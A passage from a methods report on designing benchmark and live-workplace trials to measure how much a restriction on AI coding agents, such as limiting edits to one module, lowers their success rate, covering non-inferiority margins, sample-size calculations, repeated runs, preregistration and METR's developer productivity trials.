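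The written plan should also state who reviews the patches, how the team settles disagreements, and whether a request for a small correction counts as a rejection. If the team uses human patches as a baseline, the plan must also state whether the margin applies before or after the adjustment. Dividing by 68% turns a 4-point loss into a loss of about 6 points, which exceeds a 5-point margin even though the patches and verdicts are the same.

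## How many tasks and runs are needed, and how to analyse them

A team that would accept a loss of up to 3 percentage points on its main outcome may need more than a thousand tasks to show that the true loss is smaller than that. None of the constraint studies described so far used that many. A short calculation gives the number of tasks needed and shows when repeated runs can make up for having too few.

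### The margin of error in a paired comparison

When an agent attempts every task once with the constraint and once without it, each task can get a score of +1 if the agent solved it only with the constraint, −1 if only without it, and 0 if the outcome was the same both times. The average score is d, the difference in success rate.

How precisely the study measures d depends on how much the scores vary. Their variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average score. Both −1 and +1 have a square of 1, so the average squared score is simply q, the share of tasks whose outcome changed. The variance is therefore q − d², and with n tasks the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in d, is:

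standard error = √((q − d²) ÷ n)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of d. For example, if outcomes change on 15% of 500 tasks and the gains and losses nearly cancel, the standard error is √(0.15 ÷ 500), or 1.7 points, and the interval is about ±3.4 points.

If each arm had its own 500 tasks and a success rate near 60%, the interval for the difference between their success rates would be about ±6.1 points, because one arm might get easier tasks by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference on each task whenever two systems have attempted the same tasks.

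The formula gives ±39 points for the invented ten-task study, in which two tasks were lost and two gained. The two harnesses in *From Evidence to Action* had different results on 134 of 570 cases. The gap between them was 2.8 points, and the formula gives an interval from −1.2 to +6.8, so either harness could be better.

When only a few tasks change, an exact test is more reliable than the formula. If the constraint has no effect, each changed task is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. With 12 changed tasks, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would then occur by chance about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15%. This is McNemar's test, which Lewis used to compare harnesses.

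Kozyrev and colleagues used the same reasoning to test whether written guidance helped an agent more than simply running it again. In each repository, they ran the agent on 20 to 26 tasks, once with the guidance and once without it, and looked only at the tasks where one run did better. In the most promising case, the agent solved 20 of 26 tasks with the guidance and 16 without it. None of the results was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.29. With so few tasks, the guided run would have had to do better on about four out of five of the tasks where the results differed to reach significance. Even with all 69 tasks combined, it would have had to do better on two out of three. The guidance may have helped, but this test could have detected only a large effect.

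### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no loss"

A small study will often find no significant difference even when a constraint does real harm, because the study's confidence interval is wide. If a team treats this result as proof of safety, running fewer tasks makes a harmful constraint more likely to pass.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the constraint. It starts from the assumption that the true loss is at least as large as the margin. The team can reject that assumption only if the whole 95% interval lies above the margin, so for a 3-point margin the lower end must be above −3. A constraint whose true loss equals the margin then has a 2.5% chance of passing, and one with a larger loss has a smaller chance. These intervals show how the two questions can have different answers:

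| 95% interval for the difference, in points | Significant difference? | Rules out a 3-point loss? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to +2 | No | Yes |
| −8 to +3 | No | No |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Yes, a loss | Yes |
| −5 to −1 | Yes, a loss | No |

In the third row, the constraint almost certainly does some harm, but less than the team had agreed to accept.

*Stateful CARS* (2026) is a real example of the second row. It tested a guard that can reject an agent's actions, with a non-inferiority margin of 10 points set in advance. Six versions of the experiment used the same 15 tasks, and four of them failed the non-inferiority test only because their intervals were wider than the margin. The paper rightly leaves the question open and estimates that answering it would take 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

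An equivalence test must also rule out a gain larger than the margin. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) describes both tests and notes that passing either controls the risk of error without proving that the true difference is within the limits. A team deciding whether to adopt a constraint usually needs only the non-inferiority test, since an unexpected gain would be welcome.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets the margin before seeing the data, at either the smallest difference that matters in practice or a tolerance someone has already stated. *ETA* (2026) instead measured how much results varied between setups that should have behaved identically, and used the largest of those differences as its margin. It did this before looking at the main result, which prevents some abuse. But noise determines how small a difference an experiment can detect, which may be very different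 from the loss a team would accept. Under this rule, a careless experiment with noisier results would get a wider margin.

### From a margin to a number of tasks

The team also needs a good chance of passing a constraint that really is harmless. This chance is the study's power, and 80% is a common target. To have 80% power with a 2.5% risk of passing a constraint that costs the full margin, the margin must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors wide. If the true difference is zero, this gives:

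number of tasks = 2.8² × q ÷ margin²

For a 3-point margin and outcomes that change on 15% of tasks, the answer is 7.84 × 0.15 ÷ 0.03², or about 1,307 tasks. Other values give:

| Share of tasks that change | 2-point margin | 3-point margin | 5-point margin | 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 871 | 314 | 78 |
| 15% | 2,940 | 1,307 | 470 | 118 |
| 25% | 4,900 | 2,178 | 784 | 196 |

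Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks. These figures also assume that the constraint causes no loss. If it causes a 1-point loss, only 2 points separate the true loss from a 3-point margin, and the team needs about 2,940 tasks instead of 1,307. A team that expects a small loss should include it when calculating the number of tasks, or the study will probably fail to confirm that an acceptable constraint is within the margin.

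The team can estimate q from a pilot. If it runs both arms once on 100 tasks and 15 outcomes change, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%. A 3-point margin would then require between about 810 and 2,030 tasks, so planning for exactly 15% is optimistic. Ideally, a script would report only how many outcomes changed, not the direction, so that nobody is tempted to adjust the margin after seeing the pilot results.

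### Tasks from the same repository

The calculation so far treats every task as independent, but a constraint may affect many tasks in one repository in the same way. A rule that limits edits to one directory might do no harm in a project with separate parts but a great deal of harm in one where every change touches shared code. Twenty tasks from the second project therefore provide less information than twenty from different projects.

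If each repository supplies m tasks, and the correlation between the differences on two tasks from the same repository is r, the team has to multiply the number of tasks by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 tasks per repository and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, which raises the requirement from 1,307 tasks to about 2,550, drawn from about 128 repositories. Using five tasks per repository lowers the total to about 1,570 but requires about 314 repositories, each with its own working environment.

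Even a correlation of 0.05 matters a great deal when a benchmark has few repositories. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 repositories (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026, *Beyond Resolution Rates*). If each supplied an equal share, the multiplier would be about 3, and the earlier interval of ±3.4 points would widen to about ±5.9. Unequal shares would widen it further. Miller found that treating related questions as independent in one reading test made the standard error of a model's score about a third of its proper size. Pairing removes some of this problem, because subtracting one arm's results from the other's cancels any difficulty that a repository's tasks share, but it doesn't cancel differences in how the constraint affects each repository.

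The team can account for related tasks with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole repositories instead of single tasks. Ordinary versions need a fair number of repositories, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns that they can't make up for having very few. This isn't a problem for a team that only wants a result for one repository, but that result can't be generalised to others.

### What repeated runs add

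Running the same agent several times on each task is often easier than finding new tasks, but it makes the estimate of one arm's success rate only slightly more precise. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 runs by four pairings of model and harness. They found that agreement among the outcomes of repeated runs on the same task was between 0.71 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 means that every run of a task has the same outcome. At 0.75, running every task four times narrows the interval around the success rate by only about 10%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which extra runs don't change.

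Repeats help much more when the team compares two arms. Subtraction removes the difficulty of each task, which caused most of that uncertainty. What remains is the variation between runs, which repeats can average out, and any real differences in the constraint's effect from task to task, which they can't. Miller's formula for the variance of the difference separates the two. With K runs per task in each arm, it is:

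variance = (variation in the true effect + run variation in both arms ÷ K) ÷ n

Suppose the agent solves about 60% of tasks in each arm and its repeated runs agree to the same degree, 0.75. The run variation is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.06 per arm, or 0.12 in total. This means that 12% of tasks would change between identical runs, close to the median of 13% that Liu and Han measured on hard tasks. If 15% change when the team adds the constraint, the remaining 0.03 comes from real differences in its effect. Four runs per arm reduce the 0.12 to 0.03, so the total falls from 0.15 to 0.06. For a 3-point margin, treating tasks as independent, the team would need:

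| Runs per task in each arm | Tasks | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,307 | 2,614 |
| 2 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 4 | 523 | 4,184 |
| 10 | 366 | 7,320 |

Compared with one run per arm, four runs per arm cut the number of tasks needed by 60% but raise the total number of runs by 60%. A team with plenty of tasks should therefore run each one once per arm. Most teams, however, have too few tasks. Kozyrev and colleagues obtained only 119 usable tasks from one project, enough for a margin of about 10 points with one run per arm, 6.3 with four, and 5.3 with ten. Even unlimited runs would not reduce the margin below about 4.4 points.

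Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that repeated runs can be even more valuable when the two systems are very similar. In one SWE-bench Verified comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of that from run variation. Averaging the results over five successive stages of training raised the measured difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. The arms of a constraint study use the same model, so they may be just as similar, but a constraint can also make particular tasks impossible. In the security experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, the strictest policy ruled out seven of the 89 tasks. More repeats would not change how much the result depends on whether a benchmark includes such tasks.

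Repeated runs also don't reduce the differences between repositories. With 20 related tasks per repository, as in the earlier example, four runs per arm lower the number of tasks needed only from about 2,550 to about 1,760.

In Khatri's simulation, going from three runs to ten with 17 tasks raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. These figures suggest that extra repeats do help, although Khatri concluded that they barely do. Smaller effects still required more tasks, with about 120 to 200 needed to detect a 10-point effect with 80% power.

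*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These figures allow only for variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so a difference detected with that many runs might not appear on 500 other tasks.

The analysis also needs to account for repeated runs of the same task. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) ran each of its 200 pairs of tasks three times in each condition. It averaged the three results for each condition, subtracted one average from the other, and counted each pair once when calculating its intervals. In the example above, treating four runs of one task as four separate tasks would make the interval about 21% too narrow. The error grows as the constraint's effect varies more between tasks.

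ANCHOR reports no repeated runs, and the security experiment has three runs per task but no error intervals. Readers need the outcome of every run in both arms to calculate q or reconstruct a paired interval, and those outcomes would be enough even if the logs stayed private.

### What 4,620 runs could rule out

The experiment in Nguyen (2026), *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, was larger and better planned than most. Nguyen gave a small open model 231 bug-fixing tasks from 15 Python repositories. Four arms each changed one detail of the prompts, and a fifth used the standard prompts. Nguyen ran every task four times in each arm, for a total of 4,620 runs.

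None of the four changes had a statistically significant effect. The largest estimated effect was a loss of 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +0.4. Despite the size of the experiment, a team with a 3-point margin could not have accepted this change. A team with a 5-point margin could have accepted it on the ordinary interval, but Nguyen also calculated wider intervals to allow for making four comparisons, and the one for this change reached −5.1. The choice of interval would have decided the outcome for that team, so a team has to make that choice beforehand.

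The loss also looks smaller because the model was weak. In 20 runs per task, the model never solved 135 of the 231 tasks in any arm. On the other 96, the same result is a loss of about 5 points. Tasks the model can't solve shrink both the measured loss and its interval, so any margin in percentage points is easier to meet. A margin therefore only makes sense for a particular mix of tasks, and the team should choose a mix that resembles its real work.

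### Picking a winner and testing it again

Nguyen also tried three times to improve the agent. Each attempt began with a screen, in which Nguyen ran several modified versions and the original twice on the same 48 tasks. Nguyen then compared the version that solved the most tasks with the original on new tasks, with four runs per task.

| Best version from | Lead in the screen | Difference on new tasks |
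|---|---|---|
| First screen, five versions | +6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| Second screen, two versions | +1.0 points | −0.39 points |
| Third screen, two versions | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

None of the three met the standard Nguyen had set in advance. Their leads disappeared, as one would expect from selection. If all five versions in the first screen had been as good as the original, the best would still have led it by an average of 2.4 points, because the winner is usually a version that had good luck, which doesn't carry over to new runs. Nguyen estimates that a lead of 6.2 points or more would have appeared about 9% of the time with no real improvement.

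The third version is harder to judge. It succeeded in 118 of 512 runs on the new tasks, compared with 97 for the original. That gap is 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from variation between runs, so the version would probably do better again on the same tasks. But three of the 19 repositories accounted for most of the net gain, and a test that treated repositories as the units gave a p-value of 0.04, above the plan's limit of 0.025. The version may well be better on these tasks without being better elsewhere. Nguyen had also estimated that the test had only about an even chance of confirming a gain of the required size, so failing it is weak evidence that the version doesn't help.

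The same selection effect can make a constraint look harmless. A team might try five wordings of "edit only files in the export directory" and keep the one with the smallest loss. That wording's result in the screen will probably be too favourable, so the team needs fresh tasks to measure the loss accurately. Fresh tasks soon run out. By the end, Nguyen's experiments had used 479 of 579 validated tasks, and 68 of the remaining 100 came from a single repository.

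A screen can still be useful for finding versions that don't work at all. In Nguyen's case, ranking the versions reliably would have taken about 830 runs each, more than the confirmation. It is usually better to keep the screen small and save most of the tasks for one good confirmation.

### Writing the analysis down first

Preregistration means fixing a dated plan before anyone sees the results. Nguyen's simulations show that false successes can be much more common without it. A version of the agent that had no effect on any repository met the standard for confirmation in at most 1.9% of simulations. If the analyst dropped the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, the rate rose to 32% with 72 tasks and 41% with 200, so having more tasks made the problem worse. A team that reviews only the tasks that failed under the constraint runs the same risk. A fixed plan doesn't prevent every false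 success. A version that worsened results in a fifth of the repositories and improved them elsewhere, with no effect on average, still passed about 8% of the time.

The plan has to state the main outcome, the margin, the rules for excluding tasks and repeating runs, and the exact analysis. The analysis must specify how repeated runs are combined and whether the units are tasks or repositories. The third version in Nguyen's study shows that the choice of unit can change the conclusion.

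If the study tests several constraints, the plan also needs a rule for handling multiple comparisons. If five constraints have no effect and the team tests each one separately at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to have an effect is about 23%. Nguyen used Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that applies this correction to every comparison, including those a team might prefer to leave out. The library also calculates standard errors for related tasks and the number of tasks a study needs.

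The team must also decide when to stop running tasks. If it checks the interval after every hundred tasks and stops as soon as the constraint passes, the constraint is more likely to pass by chance. The team can either wait until all the runs are finished before checking or use a method designed for repeated checks, which requires stronger evidence at each check.

Things will still go wrong during the study. Technical failures stopped Nguyen's experiment three times and interrupted 24 runs. Nguyen repeated only those runs and recorded the interruptions before seeing any outcomes. Nguyen later checked that counting the interrupted runs as failures did not change the conclusions. A team can depart from its plan for a good reason as long as it reports the change and also shows the result of the original analysis.

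## Running the comparison in live development work

Benchmarks miss much of how a constraint affects a working team. A developer may have to wait for a blocked agent, reword a request to suit the rule, or give up and do the job by hand. To measure these effects, a company has to assign the constraint at random during ordinary work. METR has twice run a randomized trial on a related question, whether developers finish tasks faster with AI than without it. Many of the problems it met would also affect a trial of a constraint.

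### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't tailor them to the result.

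Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is a result about older tools. Their mistaken beliefs are still a good reason not to judge a constraint by asking developers whether it slows them down.

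The forecasts were more useful for predicting which tasks would take longest. Their correlation with the actual times was about 0.6. Before adjustment, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance they also had slightly longer forecasts. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the difference to 19%. The adjustment was safe because the developers made their forecasts before they knew which tasks would be done with AI.

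METR also checked whether developers followed their assignments. It found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings, and some AI use in about 84% of the recorded tasks that allowed it. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) reports that developers left only 13 tasks unfinished, split about evenly between tasks that allowed AI and tasks that did not.

### Why METR distrusted its second trial

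METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider its data unreliable. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the 10 developers who had taken part before (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (−15% to +9%), but both intervals include zero.

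The main problem was that developers had come to rely on AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. The trial therefore lacked many of the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time, so METR (2026) thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers choosier.

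Some developers didn't finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of theirs. If developers give up on hard tasks only when they can't use AI, the tasks finished without AI will be easier, and AI will look less helpful than it is.

Time records were also doubtful because developers worked on other things while their agents ran. If a developer supervises three agents on separate tasks for an hour, recording an hour for each task counts the same hour three times. Dividing the hour equally ignores that one agent may have needed most of the developer's attention.

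TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these would have shown unusually large speedups. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speedup, so the 20% figure is a rough illustration of how much the missing data could matter. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it treats the trial as very weak evidence of how much.

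### METR's redesigns and other company trials

METR has proposed six ways forward. Each could also help a study of a constraint:

| METR's proposal | Possible use for a constraint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Developers may tolerate an unpopular rule for two weeks | Bugs that appear later go unnoticed |
| Observational data | Logs show how often agents do what the rule would forbid | Teams choose their own rules |
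| Questionnaires and time-use studies | Developers explain why they needed exceptions | Developers can be wrong about the effect on their speed |
| Fixed tasks | Nobody can withhold an awkward task | The tasks may not resemble ordinary work |
| Evaluations of agents working alone | Each task can run in both arms | Nobody reviews, waits or steps in to help |
| Assigning whole developers to one arm | Each person works under one rule | There are fewer units to compare, and people may leave if they dislike their arm |

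In an exploratory observational analysis of its own staff's work, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long each task in 5,305 Claude Code logs from seven people would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. This approach takes far fewer resources than a trial, but the time without AI is only an estimate, and a similar study of a constraint would have to estimate how each run would have gone without it.

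*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) describes a one-day trial in August 2026 that randomised 6,806 employees of an IT services company based in India, with about 5,000 expected to attend. Each participant attempted 14 fixed programming tasks in one of three arms: no AI, a weaker model, or a choice of weaker and stronger models. The company removed everyone's existing AI access without notice, and participants learned their arm only when they first logged in, so nobody could pick tasks to suit it. The registration, last updated on 10 August, contains no results. A one-day trial also can't show what happens when colleagues review the code or when users find a bug a month later.

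Ordinary business can interrupt longer trials. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three company trials from 2022 and 2023 that gave some developers access to GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders months later raised this to 42.5%, but Microsoft then ended the trial early because developers in the control group wanted the tool too. Accenture abandoned a further trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants.

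Cui and colleagues combined the three main trials and estimated that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 26%. The trials included 4,867 developers, but the 95% interval still runs from about 6% to 46%, partly because output varied so much from week to week. A company planning a constraint trial should therefore get managers to commit to an end date and should save the data as it arrives.

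### Measuring more than the diff

Coding agents can increase the amount of code developers write far more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. After developers adopted agents that work alongside them, such as Claude Code, they produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but only 20% more releases, the packaged versions of a program that its users install.

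The researchers at MIT and Wharton attribute the difference largely to work people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They didn't assign the tools at random, so the estimates depend on how well the matching worked. Similar trends before adoption and tests with other kinds of coding tools support the matching. The study has only indirect evidence about quality and doesn't cover software companies build for internal use.

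*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 companies. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and more changes needed revision. A constraint could lead agents to edit fewer files, which may make their changes quicker to review, but requests for exceptions would take up reviewers' time. A trial that measured only whether each diff worked would miss both effects.

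Lines of code are an especially poor outcome measure. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, even though they took longer. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't imply eight times as much research. Using his models, he estimates that the increase from coding agents is more than twofold if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his METR colleagues disagree.

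### A trial of one constraint

Suppose a company has 30 teams that together give agents about 250 tickets (written requests for work, such as bug reports) a week. To keep agents from changing other teams' code, the company is considering a rule that an agent may edit code outside the module named in the ticket only if a person approves. It would accept a drop of up to 5 percentage points in the agents' success rate.

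Tickets in both arms name a module, so that all agents get the same hint about where the problem lies. In the constrained arm, the harness makes every other module read-only, and an agent that needs to edit one can ask for approval, giving the file and the reason. In the other arm, the agent can edit any module.

Developers in both arms keep the agent, so none of them has to go back to working by hand. This should reduce METR's main selection problem, but that is an inference from how the trials differ, and no result from METR's data tests it. Developers could still withhold tickets that they expect to cross several modules. Suppose they withhold 20% of tickets, and the rule would lower success by 15 percentage points on those tickets and by 1 point on the rest. The trial would measure a loss of 1 point, while the loss across all tickets would be 3.8 points. The company should therefore enter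 every eligible ticket automatically and count the ones that developers complete by hand or outside the trial.

### Which tickets enter, and when they freeze

A ticket is eligible if the team would normally give it to an agent and the ticket's author can name a module. The company leaves out emergencies, because nobody should wait for an approval while a service is down. It keeps tickets that probably need changes in several modules, because the rule could do the most harm on these. Leaving them out would make the rule look safer than it would be in daily use.

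Exclusions should depend only on facts known before assignment. In the Microsoft trial, Cui and colleagues started with 1,746 people and kept 1,521, excluding people who weren't software developers, people who changed organisations, and one person who had used Copilot before the trial. Job type and earlier use are safe grounds for exclusion, but people can change organisations after assignment, so a trial that excludes them should report how many it lost from each arm.

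Every Monday, each team freezes its batch of eligible tickets, saving each ticket's text, the module it names, the tests that the change must pass, and a developer's forecast of the difficulty. A script then randomly assigns half of the batch to each arm. If someone later splits a ticket in two, both parts stay in the original arm and the company still counts them as one ticket. Canceled tickets stay in the data.

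Without freezing, the rule could change what people ask for. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but not for a document, so the engineer now completes four documents and eight pull requests in the same day. The same tool therefore gives a speedup of 33% on the old mix of tasks and 50% on the new one. Under a module rule, people might similarly write narrower tickets, and more tickets would then succeed even if the company got less done.

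Freezing tickets prevents this only for those already in the batch. Over several weeks, authors may start writing narrower tickets for both arms, or naming modules so broad that the rule restricts almost nothing. The company can check for this by comparing new tickets with those from the months before the trial. It should also finalize the list of modules before the first batch.

### Randomising by ticket, team or week

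| Unit | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Every team works in both arms, so differences between teams largely cancel | Developers keep switching rules, and work in one arm can affect the other |
| Team | Each team can develop habits around one rule, and the company can compare whole releases | Teams differ, and there are few of them |
| Week within a team | Each team tries both rules but follows only one at a time | Developers can save awkward tickets for an unconstrained week |

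With tickets as the unit and a success rate near 60%, the company would need about 3,000 tickets, or 12 weeks of work, to have an 80% chance of showing that a harmless rule stays within the company's 5-point margin. A paired benchmark would need far fewer tasks, but live tickets aren't paired because each appears in only one arm.

Randomising teams would require many more tickets. If 30 teams each supplied about 100 tickets and the correlation between outcomes in the same team were 0.05, the 3,000 tickets would provide only about as much information as 500 unrelated ones. The analysis also has to match the unit of assignment. Microsoft randomised some developers individually and others in teams averaging about six people, and Cui and colleagues calculated their standard errors accordingly.

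If the company alternates weeks instead, it should freeze each week's batch of tickets before announcing that week's rule. A ticket should keep its original rule even if the work runs into the next week. Each team should follow its own random order, so that a holiday or a model update doesn't fall entirely in one arm.

For this rule, randomising tickets is the best starting point because 30 teams are too few for a precise comparison. Tickets that need changes to the same function should go into the same arm as a group. If a pilot shows that work in one arm often affects the other, the company should randomise teams or weeks and accept a longer trial.

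### Exceptions and analysis by assigned arm

The trial should use the approval process that the company would adopt permanently. For example, the owner of the other module might have four working hours to answer, after which the agent has to finish without the edit. If someone on call answered within a minute during the trial but not afterwards, the company would underestimate the delays.

An exception doesn't move a ticket to the other arm. The main analysis compares all tickets assigned to the constraint with all tickets assigned to no constraint, whatever happened later. These invented results show why:

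| Tickets | Number | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained, no exception requested | 1,200 | 822 (68.5%) |
| Constrained, exception granted | 240 | 84 (35.0%) |
| Constrained, exception refused | 60 | 9 (15.0%) |
| **All constrained** | **1,500** | **915 (61.0%)** |
| **All unconstrained** | **1,500** | **930 (62.0%)** |

The rule lowers success by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to +2.5 if tickets are independent, so it narrowly meets the 5-point margin. If the company dropped tickets with exception requests, the rule would seem to raise success by 6.5 points. That gain would be misleading because agents ask for exceptions mainly on difficult tickets, so the company would be removing difficult tickets from the constrained arm but not from the unconstrained arm.

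Every ticket stays in the analysis, in the arm it was assigned to, whatever happens after assignment. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a study of when written guidance reaches an agent, warns against estimating the average effect only from runs that received the guidance or from runs selected by their final patches. In this trial, a ticket that produces no patch counts as a failure, and a ticket stays in the constrained arm even if a developer switches off the rule for it.

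If people grant nearly every exception request, the two arms will be very similar and the comparison will provide little evidence about a stricter rule. Cui and colleagues had a related problem because many developers offered Copilot never used it. They reported the effect of offering the tool and also estimated its effect on developers who used it because of the offer. The second estimate is valid only if the offer had no effect on developers who didn't use the tool. A similar calculation would be hard to defend here, because considering an exception request delays the ticket even when the request is granted. The company can instead report the exception rate next to the main result and test a stricter rule separately.

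### Spillover between tickets

Spillover happens when the treatment of one ticket affects the outcome of another. An unconstrained agent might repair a shared function on Tuesday, so that a constrained agent no longer needs to edit it on Wednesday. The rule then looks less harmful than it would if it applied to every ticket. If the harness saves notes for later sessions, an agent in one arm can also use what an agent in the other arm learned, so each arm needs its own notes.

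The rule can also affect both arms through the reviewers they share. If exception requests take up so much of reviewers' time that success falls by 3 points in both arms, and the rule lowers it by a further 1 point in the constrained arm, the trial will show a loss of only 1 point. Applying the rule to all tickets could double the number of requests and lower success by considerably more than 4 points.

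The company can look for spillover by randomly assigning half of the teams to apply the rule to 25% of their tickets and the other half to apply it to 75%. If tickets without the rule do worse in the 75% teams than in the 25% teams, spillover is a likely reason. With 15 teams in each group, this comparison can detect only a large effect. Logs of which shared files the agents changed and how long each review waited can add some detail.

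### Outcomes, harm limits and records

The main outcome could be whether the company merges a change within 14 days of assignment and doesn't need to undo or repair it in the following 30 days. Tickets with no merged change count as failures. Someone who doesn't know which arm the ticket was in should decide whether a later repair was fixing the agent's change. Reviewers should apply the same written merge standard to both arms.

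The company should also measure how long each ticket takes to merge and reach users, how long agents wait for approval, and how much time people spend on approvals, reviews and rewriting. Timestamps can show waiting time, but not how much attention a person gave to a ticket. To measure attention, the company could observe a random sample of work sessions. It should also record token costs, which can reach millions of dollars a year in a large company (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*).

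A trial that randomises tickets can show what share of tickets reach users and how soon. One release will often contain tickets from both arms, so the trial can't show whether the rule changes the total number of releases. To measure that, the company would have to randomise teams, or time periods long enough to contain several releases.

Before the trial starts, the company should name someone outside the participating teams to watch for harm. That person sees the results for each arm and can pause the trial under written rules:

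- Any data loss or security breach traced to a trial ticket pauses both arms until someone has investigated.
- Six serious incidents that all come from one arm pause that arm. If incidents are equally likely in both, the first six will all fall in the same arm about 3% of the time.
- After 1,000 and 2,000 tickets, the constrained arm stops if the whole 95% interval for its success rate shows a loss greater than 5 points. At 1,000 tickets, this would take a measured loss of about 11 points.

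The checks on success use merges within 14 days, because waiting for later repairs would take too long. These checks don't make a harmful rule more likely to pass, since the company never stops the trial early to adopt the rule. If the trial stops early for another reason, the company should still report all the tickets assigned up to that point.

For each ticket, the company keeps these records:

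| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Before assignment | Frozen text, module, required tests, difficulty forecast and exact version of the code |
| Assignment | Batch, arm, time and any linked tickets |
| Agent's work | Full log, model and harness versions, blocked edits, exception requests, answers, waiting times and tokens |
| Review | The agent's diff, the final merged diff, comments, and time spent by people |
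| Afterwards | Release date, repairs, reversals and incidents |

The company should keep both the agent's original diff and the merged one, because a developer may fix a poor change before merging it. If the company saved only the final version, it would credit the agent with the developer's work. It should also keep records of tickets that never entered the trial, including at least their number, module and reason for exclusion. If outsiders will check the results, the access agreement should cover all of these records.

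### Replaying tickets without merging

A cheaper option is to copy real tickets and run the agent on each one in both arms, without merging the results. The company restores the code to the frozen version and removes any later comments or fixes. Customers never receive the code, and developers don't have to wait for it. If the company draws a random sample from all the tickets its teams sent to agents, nobody can withhold the difficult ones.

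Replay also restores the paired design, so if 15% of outcomes change between arms, the company needs only about 470 unrelated tickets, or 940 runs. At the average of $9.70 per session that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues found, the runs would cost about $9,100. Reviewing all 940 patches at 15 minutes each would take 235 hours and probably cost more than the runs, so the company might review only the patches that pass the tests.

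*ParanoiaEval* offers a useful pattern for blind reviews. It recruited developers with at least five years of professional experience who regularly used coding agents. It hid the model and the experimental condition, randomised the order, and asked them to imagine they were responsible for the task. For a replay, the company's own developers would be better judges of its conventions, provided they don't review tickets they remember solving.

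Exceptions are harder to replay because no module owner is there to answer requests. The company can run the constrained arm twice, once refusing every request and once granting every request immediately. Suppose the agent loses 9 points in the first run and 2 in the second. The loss under the real policy would probably fall between them, though slow answers could make it worse than the 2-point figure suggests. If the agent clearly loses more than 5 points even when every request is granted, the company has good reason to revise the rule before trying it on live work.

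Replay can't show how developers reword tickets, correct an agent halfway through or respond to delays. It also can't show what happens to a change after merging, because replayed changes are never merged. A company that runs a live trial can replay a sample of the same tickets in both arms to see how much these things matter. If the rule lowers success by 6 points in replay but by only 1 point in live work, developers may be helping constrained runs succeed that would otherwise fail. The records of their time would then show how much time that help takes.
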